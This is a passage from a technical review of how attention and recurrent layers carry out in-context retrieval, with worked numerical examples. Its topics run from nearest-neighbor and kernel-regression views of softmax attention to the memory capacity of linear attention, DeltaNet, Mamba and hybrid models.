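This result qualifies the earlier finding that softmax is optimal for a single fixed mark. When the task is modestly enlarged, a different normalization works better. The model still learns the possible directions in training and uses the prompt only to select among them.

### When the prompt has to reveal the rule

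Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism for Sample-Efficient In-Context Learning for Sparse Retrieval Tasks*, study a task in which the network cannot know in advance what makes a token relevant. The prompt consists of worked examples. Each example has $m$ numbers, one per token, followed by a label that equals one of them. Which one it is, the first or the second or another, stays the same within a prompt and changes between prompts. For instance:

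4, 7, 7 → 7;  1, 5, 8 → 5;  6, 2, 9 → ?

The first example leaves the second and third places as candidates. The second example rules out the third place, so the answer is 2. In single-location regression, the informative token has a known mark but an unknown place. Here the rule is the place itself, which the model has to infer from the examples.

Abernethy and colleagues construct a transformer that does this step by step. Each label first attends to the numbers in its own example that resemble it, which gives the candidate places. Each label then attends to the earlier labels and combines their candidates to choose a place that fits all the examples so far. Finally, the network copies the number at that place in the new example. The construction works with softmax attention and one head per layer.

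In a harder variant, the label is the sum of $s$ of the numbers. Picking the $s$ places independently can fail. If the true places are 1 and 2, but 1 and 3 also happen to fit the examples, independent picks might give 2 and 3, which don't fit the examples together. The construction therefore finds one place, subtracts its number from the label, and searches for the next. The number of examples it needs for an error of order $\varepsilon$ grows as $s\log(m/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, so doubling the number of candidate places increases this number only slightly.

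The analysis also covers how to find where one example ends and the next begins, a step the regression papers skip. In a prompt of Shakespeare quotations followed by the names of the plays, a slash might separate each quotation from its play and a semicolon might separate the examples, but the quotations also contain colons and dashes that could be mistaken for separators. The proposed mechanism tries every pair of separators and keeps the pair that splits the prompt into the most plausible pieces, judged by what the model learned in training. A transformer can do this with a fixed number of layers, but the construction uses a separate head for each possible pair.

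A construction proves that a network could work this way. To see whether trained ones do, Abernethy and colleagues trained transformers with eight layers and one head per layer on examples with five numbers. With Gaussian numbers, one example was enough to bring the loss to zero, because two random real numbers are practically never equal. With numbers that are all +1 or −1, each example eliminates only about half of the wrong places, and the loss stayed above zero for the first three or four examples, until one place remained. In both cases, the transformers did about as well as any method could.

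In the task with five numbers and one relevant place, the attention weights in the last layer were concentrated on the correct place, as in the construction. In layer 6, the predicting tokens attended to the earlier labels, which resembles the step that combines the candidates. With ten numbers and three relevant places, the last layer still spread its weight almost evenly over the three correct places, but the attention in layer 6 followed no recognizable pattern. The evidence is therefore much better for the final lookup than for how the network arrives at the rule.

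## Matching a query to similar examples

In the retrieval task of Abernethy and colleagues, all the worked examples in a prompt help to identify one rule, which then applies to every query. In nearest-neighbor prediction, each query has its own relevant example, the one whose input is most similar to it. For example, a doctor might search notes on several hundred earlier patients for the one whose age and test results are closest to a new patient's, and expect a similar outcome. No fixed direction $k^*$ marks the closest patient in advance, so attention has to compare the query with every example.

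### Attention as an average over neighbors

A softer version of the method averages the labels of all examples and gives nearby ones more weight. The statisticians Nadaraya and Watson each proposed such an estimator in 1964. With keys $k_i$, values $v_i$, a query $q$ and Gaussian weights, it is

$$\hat f(q) = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|k_i - q\|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

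The number $h$ is the bandwidth. Examples much farther than $h$ from the query have almost no influence.

If all keys and queries have length 1, then $\|k_i - q\|^2 = 2 - 2\,q^\top k_i$, and the weight becomes $\exp(-1/h^2)\exp(q^\top k_i/h^2)$. The first factor is the same for every example and cancels. This leaves softmax attention with scores divided by $h^2$, as Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) set out in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*. The divisor is the softmax temperature, so the bandwidth $h$ is the square root of the temperature.

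Suppose that three examples have inner products 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 with the query, and labels 2, 5 and −1. Multiplying the scores by $1/h^2$ gives:

| Multiplier $1/h^2$ | Bandwidth $h$ | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.441, 0.361, 0.198 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.721, 0.265, 0.013 | 2.76 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.000 | 2.05 |

With a multiplier of 20, the prediction is close to 2, the label of the nearest example. The plain average of the three labels is also 2, so the weights are needed to distinguish recall from averaging here.

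The usual transformer scaling divides scores by $\sqrt d$, which corresponds to $h = d^{1/4}$. For keys with 64 entries, $h$ is about 2.8, more than the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1. If the keys and queries have that length, no example can have more than 1.28 times the weight of another. A transformer can avoid this limit because its learned matrices can lengthen the keys and queries, which scales up the scores. But if the keys differ in length, the score no longer depends on distance alone. Each weight gains a factor $\exp(\|k_i\|^2/2h^2)$, so a long key can get more weight than a closer, shorter one.

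Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, remove the condition on length by having earlier layers compute the squared distances. Their hand-built transformer has five layers and reproduces the Gaussian estimator exactly, though it needs more heads for longer prompts. They also trained transformers on smooth functions on a sphere and compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 for prompts with four examples and 0.67 for prompts with 32. The lower figure is more informative, because four points can easily correlate by chance, and it suggests that the trained networks did something similar but not identical to kernel regression.

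### Training a head to copy the nearest label

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) prove in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* that gradient descent can shrink the bandwidth to zero. Their prompts contain $n$ inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, each with a label of +1 or −1, and the target is the label of the input nearest to the query. The labels must be uncorrelated with one another given the inputs. Independent coin flips meet this condition, and with them the other examples contain no information about the answer, so the task is purely recall by similarity.

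The model is a single attention layer with one head. Li and colleagues freeze the value matrix so that attention averages the labels, and train only the matrix that combines keys and queries. The query is also a token in the prompt, with 0 in place of a label, and because no token is more similar to the query than the query itself, it would draw attention away from the examples. Each token therefore has an extra entry, which is 1 for the query and 0 for the examples. The trained matrix starts as all zeros except for one large negative number, which uses this entry to reduce the query's attention to itself.

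A uniform distribution on a sphere looks the same from every direction, so the gradient cannot favor one direction over another. Throughout training, the matrix has only two free numbers, $a$ for similarity and $b$ for the penalty on the query token. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i \exp(a\,x_i^\top x_q)}{\sum_i \exp(a\,x_i^\top x_q) + \exp(a - b)}$$

where $a$ plays the role of $1/h^2$. The loss is not convex even in these two numbers, which rules out the standard convergence arguments. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that $a$, $b$ and $b - a$ all grow without limit. The weight of the nearest example tends to 1, the query's own weight tends to 0, and so does the loss. The proof requires a strong enough initial penalty and a number of examples of at least order $\sqrt d \log d$. It also assumes exact gradients of the population risk.

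During training, $a$ grows only roughly logarithmically in the number of steps, and this determines how well the trained head performs on new kinds of data. Suppose the test inputs still lie on the sphere but may depend on each other and on the labels in any way. If an example's squared distance to the query exceeds the nearest one's by $\delta$, its weight is $\exp(-a\delta/2)$ times the nearest one's. For $\delta = 0.1$, this ratio is 0.37 at $a = 20$ and 0.007 at $a = 100$. Because $a$ grows logarithmically, the error bound falls as a power of the number of training steps, with an exponent proportional to $\delta$. The theorem guarantees little when examples with different labels are almost equally close to the query.

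In experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the special starting point with random weights and trained on small batches of data. The head still learned the rule, but more slowly with longer prompts and higher dimensions. Its error on shifted test data with a gap of 0.1 fell much faster than the training loss, because the training data had no such gap.

### Why one layer cannot take a vote of three

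A single neighbor can be misleading, so a common variant takes a majority vote among the $K$ nearest. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that one softmax attention layer cannot compute this vote directly for any odd $K$ from 3 to $n - 2$. For any choice of weights, the layer gives a wrong answer on some prompt, even among prompts where all distances to the query differ clearly.

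The obstacle is that a vote depends on rank, while a softmax weight depends on distance. The exponential for each example depends only on that example and the query. The denominator rescales all the weights equally, so it cannot change the sign of the output.

The smallest case has $K = 3$ and five examples. Let A, B and C be the three nearest to the query, in that order, with D and E farther away. If A has the label −1 and B and C have +1, the majority is +1, so B and C together must outweigh A. Now suppose D and E move closer to the query than A, while A, B and C stay where they are. The three nearest are now D, E and A. If D and E have opposite labels, the majority label is A's, even when B and C both have the other label, so A must outweigh B and C together. But the exponentials for A, B and C have not changed, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

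The full proof also has to account for constant terms and the contributions of D and E, which may not cancel. It compares each prompt with a copy in which A, B and C have the opposite labels, because taking the difference leaves only the contributions of A, B and C.

The theorem covers one layer with one head, no feed-forward network after it, and the same finite weights for all prompts. It does not show that the layer fails on most prompts or that a deeper network would fail. When $K = n$, a plain average of the labels gives the right vote. An attention function that gives equal weight to the $K$ highest scores and none to the rest also avoids the problem. Santos and colleagues point out that this is exactly $K$-nearest-neighbor averaging, because an example's weight then depends on its rank.

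### Writing down one neighbor at a time

Wu and Cao show that the same softmax layer can take the vote if it runs $K$ times and adds its output to the prompt after each run. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, except that the steps here are vectors instead of words.

Each example consists of an input $x_i$, a label $y_i$ and a position mark $p_i$. The marks are perpendicular unit vectors, so $p_i^\top p_j$ is 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. The query starts as a record that contains its input, a running total of 0 and its own mark. The score between the latest record and any token is $a$ times the inner product of their inputs, minus $b$ times the inner product of their marks, with $b$ close to $2a$ and both numbers large. The procedure then runs as follows:

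1. The query record has no mark in common with any example, so the scores rank the examples by similarity. The query's score with itself is $a - b \approx -a$, which is too low to win. Nearly all the weight goes to the nearest example.
2. The layer adds that example's label to the running total and its mark to the marks already in the record. It leaves the query's input unchanged and appends the new record to the prompt.
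3. The new record now shares a mark with the example just chosen, whose score drops by $b$. Since inner products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, a drop of $2a$ puts the example below all those not yet chosen. The next nearest example wins.
4. After $K$ runs, the running total is the sum of the $K$ nearest labels, and its sign is the result of the vote.

In the following example, five inputs have labels +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. The scores are divided by $a$, and $K = 3$.

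| Run | Scores of the five examples | Chosen | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 | first | +1 |
| 2 | −1.1, 0.7, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 | second | 0 |
| 3 | −1.1, −1.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.5 | third | −1 |

The query scores −1 in every run. The records written along the way score −3 and −5, so they don't interfere. The vote is −1, whereas the nearest example alone or a vote of all five would have given +1.

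Gradient descent can find these weights. With a frozen value matrix and data much like those of Li and colleagues, Wu and Cao train the layer on the first run only, where it must produce the nearest example's label and mark. Starting from zero, $a$ and $b$ grow without limit and their ratio $b/a$ tends to 2. A smaller ratio would sometimes leave too much weight on the query itself. Once the ratio exceeds 2, the gradient that raises $b$ almost vanishes while $a$ keeps growing, which brings the ratio back down. The layer is never trained on a second or third run, but the penalty it learned for its own mark works equally well for the marks of examples it has already chosen.

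On prompts with 40 examples in ten dimensions, the step-by-step layer was right 99.8% of the time for $K = 3$ and 98.3% for $K = 5$. Layers trained to answer directly reached 74.7% and 68.8%. When labels are assigned by coin flip, the nearest example's label matches the majority label of the nearest three examples 75% of the time and of the nearest five 68.75% of the time, so these layers had apparently learned to copy the nearest example's label. Using four heads or two layers gave almost the same accuracy.

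The theorem does not apply to those larger models, so their failure reflects training rather than what they can represent. The comparison is also somewhat unfavorable to direct answers, because each direct model had to output the complete final record, including all $K$ marks. A model trained only on the vote might do better.

### Noise, smoothness and the number of neighbors

Whether one example is better than many depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose each label is a function $f$ of the input plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and the aim is to predict $f$ at the query. Averaging $K$ labels reduces the noise part of the squared error to $\sigma^2/K$. In an example from *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (2026), the labels are coin flips of ±1 and $f$ is zero everywhere, so the squared error is exactly $1/K$, which is 1 for the nearest example alone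 and 0.1 for ten examples. Without noise, the error from using a single neighbor tends to zero as the prompt gets longer, so $K$ need not grow.

Averaging can add error because $f$ may have a different value at the more distant neighbors. Suppose $f$ at the nearest example differs from its value at the query by 0.1, and its average over the ten nearest differs by 0.5. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1.01 using the nearest example alone and 0.35 using the average of ten. The nearest example alone is more accurate when the noise variance is 0.01, with an expected squared error of 0.02 compared with 0.251.

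More generally, let $f$ change by at most $S$ per unit of distance, and let $n$ examples fill a region with $d$ dimensions evenly. The $K$ nearest examples then lie within a distance of about $(K/n)^{1/d}$, and the squared error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + S^2\left(\frac{K}{n}\right)^{2/d}$$

Increasing $K$ reduces the error from noise but increases the error from the function's steepness. The two terms balance when $K$ grows like $n^{2/(d+2)}$, the choice that *Nearest neighbor empirical processes* (2021) gives for functions of this kind. The squared error then falls like $n^{-2/(d+2)}$.

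*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a softmax head learns the right compromise from its training tasks. It shows that the best multiplier for the scores increases with $nS^2/\sigma^2$, so steeper functions and longer prompts narrow the window, and noisier labels widen it. For functions made of two linear pieces, the multiplier grows at least as fast as this ratio to the power $1/(d+2)$ and at most as fast as its square. The theorem describes the minimum of the training loss and doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches it, but heads trained with a standard optimizer behaved as predicted.

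The learned window is part of the head's parameters, so the head cannot adjust it when a prompt contains an unusually steep or flat function. In experiments by Collins and colleagues, a head trained on linear functions did well on cosine functions of the same steepness, while heads trained on cosines ten times steeper or flatter did much worse. Linear attention has no window to adjust. In the version Collins and colleagues study, attention weights are proportional to scores, so multiplying all scores by 20 leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged.

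Both kinds of averaging treat $f$ as flat near the query. A better method for smooth functions fits a curve to the nearby examples and evaluates it at the query. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can do this with noisy labels. The first layers of the construction compute each example's position relative to the query and a weight that falls with distance. Later layers build powers of the relative positions and fit a polynomial to the weighted examples by gradient descent. The construction therefore recalls a neighborhood of examples, rather than a single relevant token, and then computes the prediction from them.

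The squared error falls like $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $\alpha$ is roughly the number of derivatives that $f$ has, and no method achieves a faster rate for all such functions. With three dimensions and 1,000 examples, this expression is 0.063 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.01 for $\alpha = 3$. The number of parameters only has to grow like $\log n$, while the construction of Shen and colleagues needs a number proportional to $n$. Ching and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer on smooth functions with very little noise, and it had a lower error than a standard local polynomial fit.

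If $f$ is exactly linear, the window can cover the whole prompt. The local fit then becomes the least-squares fit from Garg and colleagues' task, and it weights distant and nearby examples equally.

### Many dimensions and curved surfaces

In high dimensions, even the nearest example is usually far from the query. The following figures are for 1,000 noisy examples and $\alpha = 1$. They omit constant factors, so they are only useful for comparing rows.

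| Dimension $d$ | Best number of neighbors, $n^{2/(d+2)}$ | Squared error, $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.53 |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples in two dimensions, a million times as many in ten, and 100 billion times as many in twenty. The best number of neighbors also shrinks as the dimension grows, because each additional neighbor is much farther away.

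Real data often vary in fewer ways than their number of entries suggests. For example, points on a globe have three coordinates, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate them. The globe's surface is a manifold with intrinsic dimension 2 in a space of dimension 3. A manifold looks flat on a small enough scale, so the distance to the nearest examples depends on the intrinsic dimension. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proved that the error of $K$-nearest-neighbor regression also depends on it.

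Shen and colleagues extended this to transformers in 2025. They assume inputs spread uniformly over a manifold of dimension $d$ in a space of dimension $D$, and functions with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For a transformer that minimizes the error on $\Gamma$ training tasks, they bound the expected squared error by

$$C_1\, n D^3 \sqrt{\frac{\log(nD\Gamma)}{\Gamma}} + C_2\, n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)} (\log n)^{1+3d/2}$$

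The second term is the kernel estimator's own error. Its exponent contains $d$ and not $D$, so for data on a two-dimensional surface in a 20-dimensional space, the table's first row gives the rate, rather than its last. The first term is the error from learning the estimator from a limited number of tasks, and it grows with the length of the prompt. In the simulations, longer prompts reduced the error faster when the transformer had been trained on more tasks.

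Shen and colleagues call their rate optimal up to logarithmic factors, but that holds for noisy labels, and theirs are noiseless. Without noise, copying the nearest label gives a squared error that falls like $n^{-2\alpha/d}$. For $\alpha = 1$, $d = 2$ and 1,000 examples, this is 0.001, whereas the rate in their bound gives 0.03. *Speeding up Monte Carlo Integration* (2023) confirms that nearest-neighbor estimates can reach the optimal rate for noiseless data, and *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation* (2025) shows how the best possible rate changes continuously from the noisy rate to the noiseless rate as the noise vanishes. The bound therefore establishes that intrinsic dimension is what matters, but a faster rate is possible in its setting. The case of noisy labels on a manifold remains open in both lines of work, because Shen and colleagues leave out the noise and Ching and colleagues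 leave out the manifold.

Inputs can also fill the whole space while the function depends on only a few directions. Ordinary distance is then misleading, because two inputs that agree in every relevant direction may be far apart in the others. The doctor's notes, for example, might include dozens of measurements unrelated to the outcome. The network therefore has to learn what counts as similar. For linear functions that depend on a few shared directions, Collins and colleagues prove that the best attention matrix, within a restricted class, discards all other directions before comparing inputs. The proof covers only noiseless labels or prompts with two examples. In experiments with ten dimensions, of which two mattered, softmax heads also found the relevant directions for quadratic and cosine functions with slightly noisy labels, but linear attention did not.

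## Storing the prompt in a memory of fixed size

A nearest-neighbor predictor and softmax attention both need the whole prompt when the query arrives. A language model that uses softmax attention stores the key and value of every earlier token in a key-value cache and compares each new query with all the stored keys. The cache grows with the prompt's length, and the total computation grows with the square of that length.

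Linear attention avoids this growth. If the weight of each token is simply its score, the layer can keep a running sum in a matrix, like the fast weights of Ba and colleagues:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = M q, \qquad M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

The matrix $M$ does not depend on the query, so the model can add each new pair to $M$ and then discard the pair. With keys and values of 64 entries each, $M$ contains 4,096 numbers, as many numbers as a cache stores for 32 tokens, and it is still that size after a million tokens. Layers that update such a fixed-size state at every token are called recurrent. They cannot go back to an earlier token once the query is known.

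### Memorizing as regression

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, describe both kinds of layer in the same terms. The key-value pairs in a prompt form a small training set. Memorizing means fitting a map $m$ from keys to values, and recalling means applying that map to the query:

$$m = \arg\min_{m \in \mathcal M} \sum_i \gamma_i\, \| v_i - m(k_i) \|^2, \qquad \text{output} = m(q)$$

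The layer fits a new map for each prompt, while the network's weights stay the same. A designer chooses the class $\mathcal M$ of allowed maps, the weight $\gamma_i$ of each pair, and the fitting procedure.

With linear maps $m(k) = Mk$ and equal weights, the exact solution is

$$M = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

provided the inverse exists. Linear attention keeps the first factor and replaces the second with the identity matrix. One step of gradient descent from $M = 0$, with step size 1, gives the same result. The missing factor corrects for overlap between keys.

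Suppose the prompt contains two pairs. The key (1, 0) has the value 1, and the key (0.6, 0.8) has the value 3. Linear attention stores $1 \cdot (1, 0) + 3 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4)$. Queried with the first key, it returns 2.8, which is the correct value of 1 plus the second value, 3, times the keys' inner product of 0.6. This unwanted contribution from other pairs is called interference. Least squares avoids this interference by solving two equations in two unknowns. It stores (1, 3) and returns exactly 1 for the first key and 3 for the second.

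The delta rule is a cheaper correction, used in a layer named DeltaNet. Before it stores a pair, it reads out what the memory already returns for the new key, and adds only the difference:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - M_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This is one gradient step on the error of the newest pair. With $\beta_t = 1$, the memory is (1, 0) after the first pair. It returns 0.6 for the second key, so the rule adds 2.4 times that key, and the memory becomes (2.44, 1.92). The second key now returns exactly 3, but the first returns 2.44 instead of 1. The delta rule therefore favors recent pairs, which helps when a fact changes later in the prompt. If the key (1, 0) first has the value 1 and later the value 4, the delta rule returns 4, linear attention returns 5, and least squares returns the average, 2.5.

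Another remedy is gating, which shrinks the old memory by some factor before each addition. In the regression, this gives older pairs smaller weights $\gamma_i$. State-space models such as Mamba-2 are equivalent to gated linear attention, and Gated DeltaNet combines gating with the delta rule.

Softmax attention computes a separate fit for each query instead of fitting one map to the whole prompt. It finds the constant that best fits the values when the keys nearest the query count most. This constant is the kernel average described earlier for keys and queries of length 1. Because the weights depend on the query, softmax attention has to keep every key-value pair.

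| Layer | Map from keys to values | Weight of a pair | Fitting procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares memory | Linear | Equal | Exact solution |
| Linear attention | Linear | Equal | One gradient step on all pairs, from zero |
| Gated linear attention | Linear | Falls with age | One gradient step on all pairs, from zero |
| DeltaNet | Linear | Equal | One gradient step per pair, in order |
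| Softmax attention | Constant around each query | Falls with distance from the query | Exact solution |

An exact fit is not always the best memory. Wang and colleagues tested several layers on a time series whose behavior changed a quarter of the way through. Linear attention did worst, and least squares with equal weights still had a high error long after the change because it could not discount the old pairs. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new ones.

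### How much fits

Now add a third pair, the key (0, 1) with the value 0. In two dimensions, this key is a combination of the other two:

$$(0, 1) = -0.75 \cdot (1, 0) + 1.25 \cdot (0.6, 0.8)$$

A linear map that returns 1 and 3 for the first two keys must therefore return $-0.75 + 3.75 = 3$ for the third, whatever value we wanted to store. The least-squares solution, (1.72, 0.96), returns 1.72, 1.80 and 0.96 instead of the stored values 1, 3 and 0. Softmax attention returns all three values to within 0.01 if it multiplies the scores by 30.

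A linear memory for keys with $d$ entries can hold arbitrary values for at most $d$ keys. Linear attention achieves this only if the keys are perpendicular and have length 1. Random keys of length 1 have inner products with variance $1/d$, so when a model recalls one of $N$ pairs with random values of ±1, the other pairs add interference with variance $(N-1)/d$. For 17 pairs and 64 dimensions, that is 0.25. In a regression task, all of this interference counts as error, but a model that recalls tokens can tolerate some of it because it only has to pick the right token from the vocabulary.

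Nonlinear maps can hold more, but every fixed-size state has a limit. If a prompt pairs 1,000 keys with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 8,192, the values alone contain 13,000 bits. If any key might be queried, a state that can hold fewer bits must lose some of the information needed to answer.

This limit does not affect every task. For the linear functions of Garg and colleagues, with 20 unknown coefficients, least squares needs only the sums $\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which contain 230 distinct numbers however many examples the prompt has. Single-location regression needs even less memory because its query is the same in every prompt, so a recurrent layer could compute the softmax average exactly from two running totals, the numerator and the denominator. Duranthon and colleagues found a risk gap between softmax and linear attention on this task, but it comes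 from how the tokens are weighted and would exist even with unlimited memory. Memory size matters when a prompt contains many unrelated items and the query comes last.

### Many lookups in one prompt

Multi-query associative recall, which Arora and colleagues designed to resemble real text more closely, creates this situation. A prompt might list A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 and then query A, C, F, E and B, for which the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Formally, the model checks at every position whether the current token has occurred before and, if so, outputs the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

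Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 entries. Gated convolutions combine earlier tokens using learned weights that depend only on distance, then multiply the result by another function of the input. They reached 90% accuracy only if their vectors had at least as many entries as the sequence had tokens. The matching key can be at any distance from the query, but a fixed set of weights suits only some distances. Such models had performed perfectly on the older version of the task, which had only one query, so the problem had gone unnoticed.

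The same weakness appeared in ordinary text. Tokens classed as recalled under the word-pair rule made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. On the recalled tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, and a gated convolution model 20 times its size had 3.43.

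*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) turned the task into regression. The keys and values are random vectors of length 1, drawn anew for each prompt, and the model has to output the value paired with the queried key, with squared error as the measure. The prompts contained 32 pairs and either 4 or 16 queries. Mamba, a state-space model whose updates depend on the input, had an error above 0.1 in every setting. With 16 queries and a model dimension of 128, its error was 0.15, compared with 0.0000002 for a transformer. If these figures are squared distances between whole vectors, always answering with the zero vector would give an error of 1, so Mamba recalled some information about the values, but imprecisely.

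Mamba matched the transformer on ordinary linear regression. It also learned sparse parity, in which the answer is the product of two entries at undisclosed positions in a list of ±1 values, while the transformer did no better than guessing. Mamba's failure was specific to recall, as the counting argument suggests. However, 32 pairs are few enough that training difficulties may also have contributed.

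Recurrent layers also need a substitute for the previous-token head that an induction head relies on, usually a short convolution that mixes the last few tokens into each key. According to Wang and colleagues, purely recurrent language models get much worse without the convolution.

### The same gap at larger scale

Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, compared a LLaMA-style softmax transformer with three alternatives, two based on linear attention and one recurrent network. They trained all four on the same 300 billion tokens, at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, the transformer averaged 56.7 on commonsense questions and the alternatives averaged between 57.9 and 58.8. The alternatives also had slightly lower perplexity on Wikipedia text.

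The result was reversed on a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model reads a long text containing a question and its answer, then has to answer the same question. The transformer scored 59.7 and the alternatives between 20.5 and 30.8. Even a transformer with 410 million parameters scored 52.3, higher than all the alternatives with 7 billion. The test used texts of up to 16,000 tokens, about twice the length used in training, which may be why the transformer didn't score higher. One of the linear-attention models slightly outscored the transformer on a benchmark of summarizing and answering questions about long documents, so a model with weak retrieval can still match a transformer on some long-text tasks.

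### Hybrid models

The comparison of pure architectures is now partly historical, because many recent open-weight models mix the two kinds of layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 4B has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer, and that Granite-4.0-H 1B has nine Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. At a ratio of three to one, the key-value cache still grows with the prompt, but only about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer used full attention.

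In an early recall experiment, Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a gated convolution model with about 350 million parameters. Its perplexity fell from 11.01 to 8.59, below the 9.44 of a pure attention model. Perplexity was 9.54 when they applied attention only at tokens that had already occurred in the text, and 12.94 when they applied it at random tokens, so the benefit depended on using attention where a lookup was likely. In the vector task of Park and colleagues, a hybrid of Mamba and attention came close to the transformer's error.

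*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid language models, the softmax layers perform the lookup, while the linear layers help construct the query and so influence what the model retrieves. The linear layers therefore do more than replace the cache with a smaller, lossy memory.

### Recurrent models in 2026

Recurrent layers have also improved. *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the regression view and replaces the single linear map with several. When a pair arrives, the layer estimates the probability that each map produced the value, based partly on how well that map predicts it. The layer then corrects each map with the delta rule, in proportion to this probability. At recall the value is unknown, so a learned gate chooses among the maps using only the input. In the example with three keys, one map could store the first two pairs and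 another the third, if the gate could tell the keys apart.

A variant, Temporal SwiLA, lets the choice of map persist from one token to the next. Lee and colleagues tested it on a recall task in which the same key has different values in different contexts, as the name "Harry" might in an essay about Harry Styles and Harry Potter. On four contexts of 32 pairs each, Temporal SwiLA was nearly perfect with a state of 4,096 numbers. Other recurrent layers needed larger states.

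They also trained language models with 374 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and tested them on commonsense questions and six tasks that require finding information in a passage. In one of the six, FDA, the model must find facts in regulatory documents.

| Model | Type | Commonsense average | Recall average | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoX | Softmax | 44.6 | 33.7 | 53.0 |
| Transformer++ | Softmax | 45.3 | 28.3 | 29.5 |
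| Hybrid Temporal SwiLA | Hybrid, 3 to 1 | 45.1 | 31.8 | 49.1 |
| Hybrid Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid, 3 to 1 | 44.3 | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| Gated Temporal SwiLA | Recurrent | 45.4 | 20.6 | 7.5 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Recurrent | 46.6 | 20.3 | 5.5 |
| DeltaNet | Recurrent | 43.7 | 17.3 | 5.4 |

The pattern from 2024 persists among the pure architectures. The best recurrent model leads on commonsense questions, but all the recurrent models trail the transformers on recall. The hybrids close most or all of that gap. Recurrent models do as well as transformers on trivia questions, perhaps because a model can answer some of these from its weights. The models are small, and no passage is longer than about 2,000 tokens. The two softmax models also differ by more than five points on recall, so the size of the gap depends on which one is the baseline.

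The new layer's update is nonlinear in the state, so Lee and colleagues had to train it one token at a time, at about half the speed of Gated DeltaNet. When generating text, however, it processed four to five times as many tokens per second as a transformer. The layer raises the limit on how much it can store but doesn't remove it, because its state is still fixed in size.

Experiments confirm that a larger state can store more. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) enlarged the state of a small linear-attention model 16-fold with only 8% more parameters, and the model stored roughly 16 times as many pairs in multi-query recall. The update rule also matters when the state is small. In the tests of *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) on sequences of 2,048 tokens, Gated DeltaNet did best at the two smallest dimensions.

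But a low recall score does not show that the state is full, because some failures occur well below capacity. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) found recurrent models that could recall 32 pairs but fell to chance when they had to retrieve 4 pairs from among many distractors. A training curriculum based on distance raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000 without changing the architecture. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to interference combined with too few training signals. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) similarly reports that linear-attention language models learn substantial recall when trained on it directly, but that standard language-model training does not reliably produce it.

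### Prompts without an end

For a prompt that never ends, even a hybrid's cache eventually outgrows any given machine. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent running for months or years therefore needs parametric memories, meaning maps with a fixed number of parameters that the model updates as it reads. They reject the alternative of keeping only the important tokens, and give this sequence of assignments as a reason:

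$$x \leftarrow 5, \quad y \leftarrow x + 5, \quad x \leftarrow 3, \quad z \leftarrow y + x$$

The final value of $z$ is 13. If the memory drops the third assignment, the result is 15, however well it remembers the others.

The example supports compression for tasks that have a compact summary. Here the memory needs to keep only the current values of the variables, not their history. The example does not show that a fixed-size memory can answer arbitrary questions about the past, and the counting argument rules that out. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that linear memories hold too few pairs. They favor small neural networks instead, which can represent more complex maps but take a lot of computation to update.

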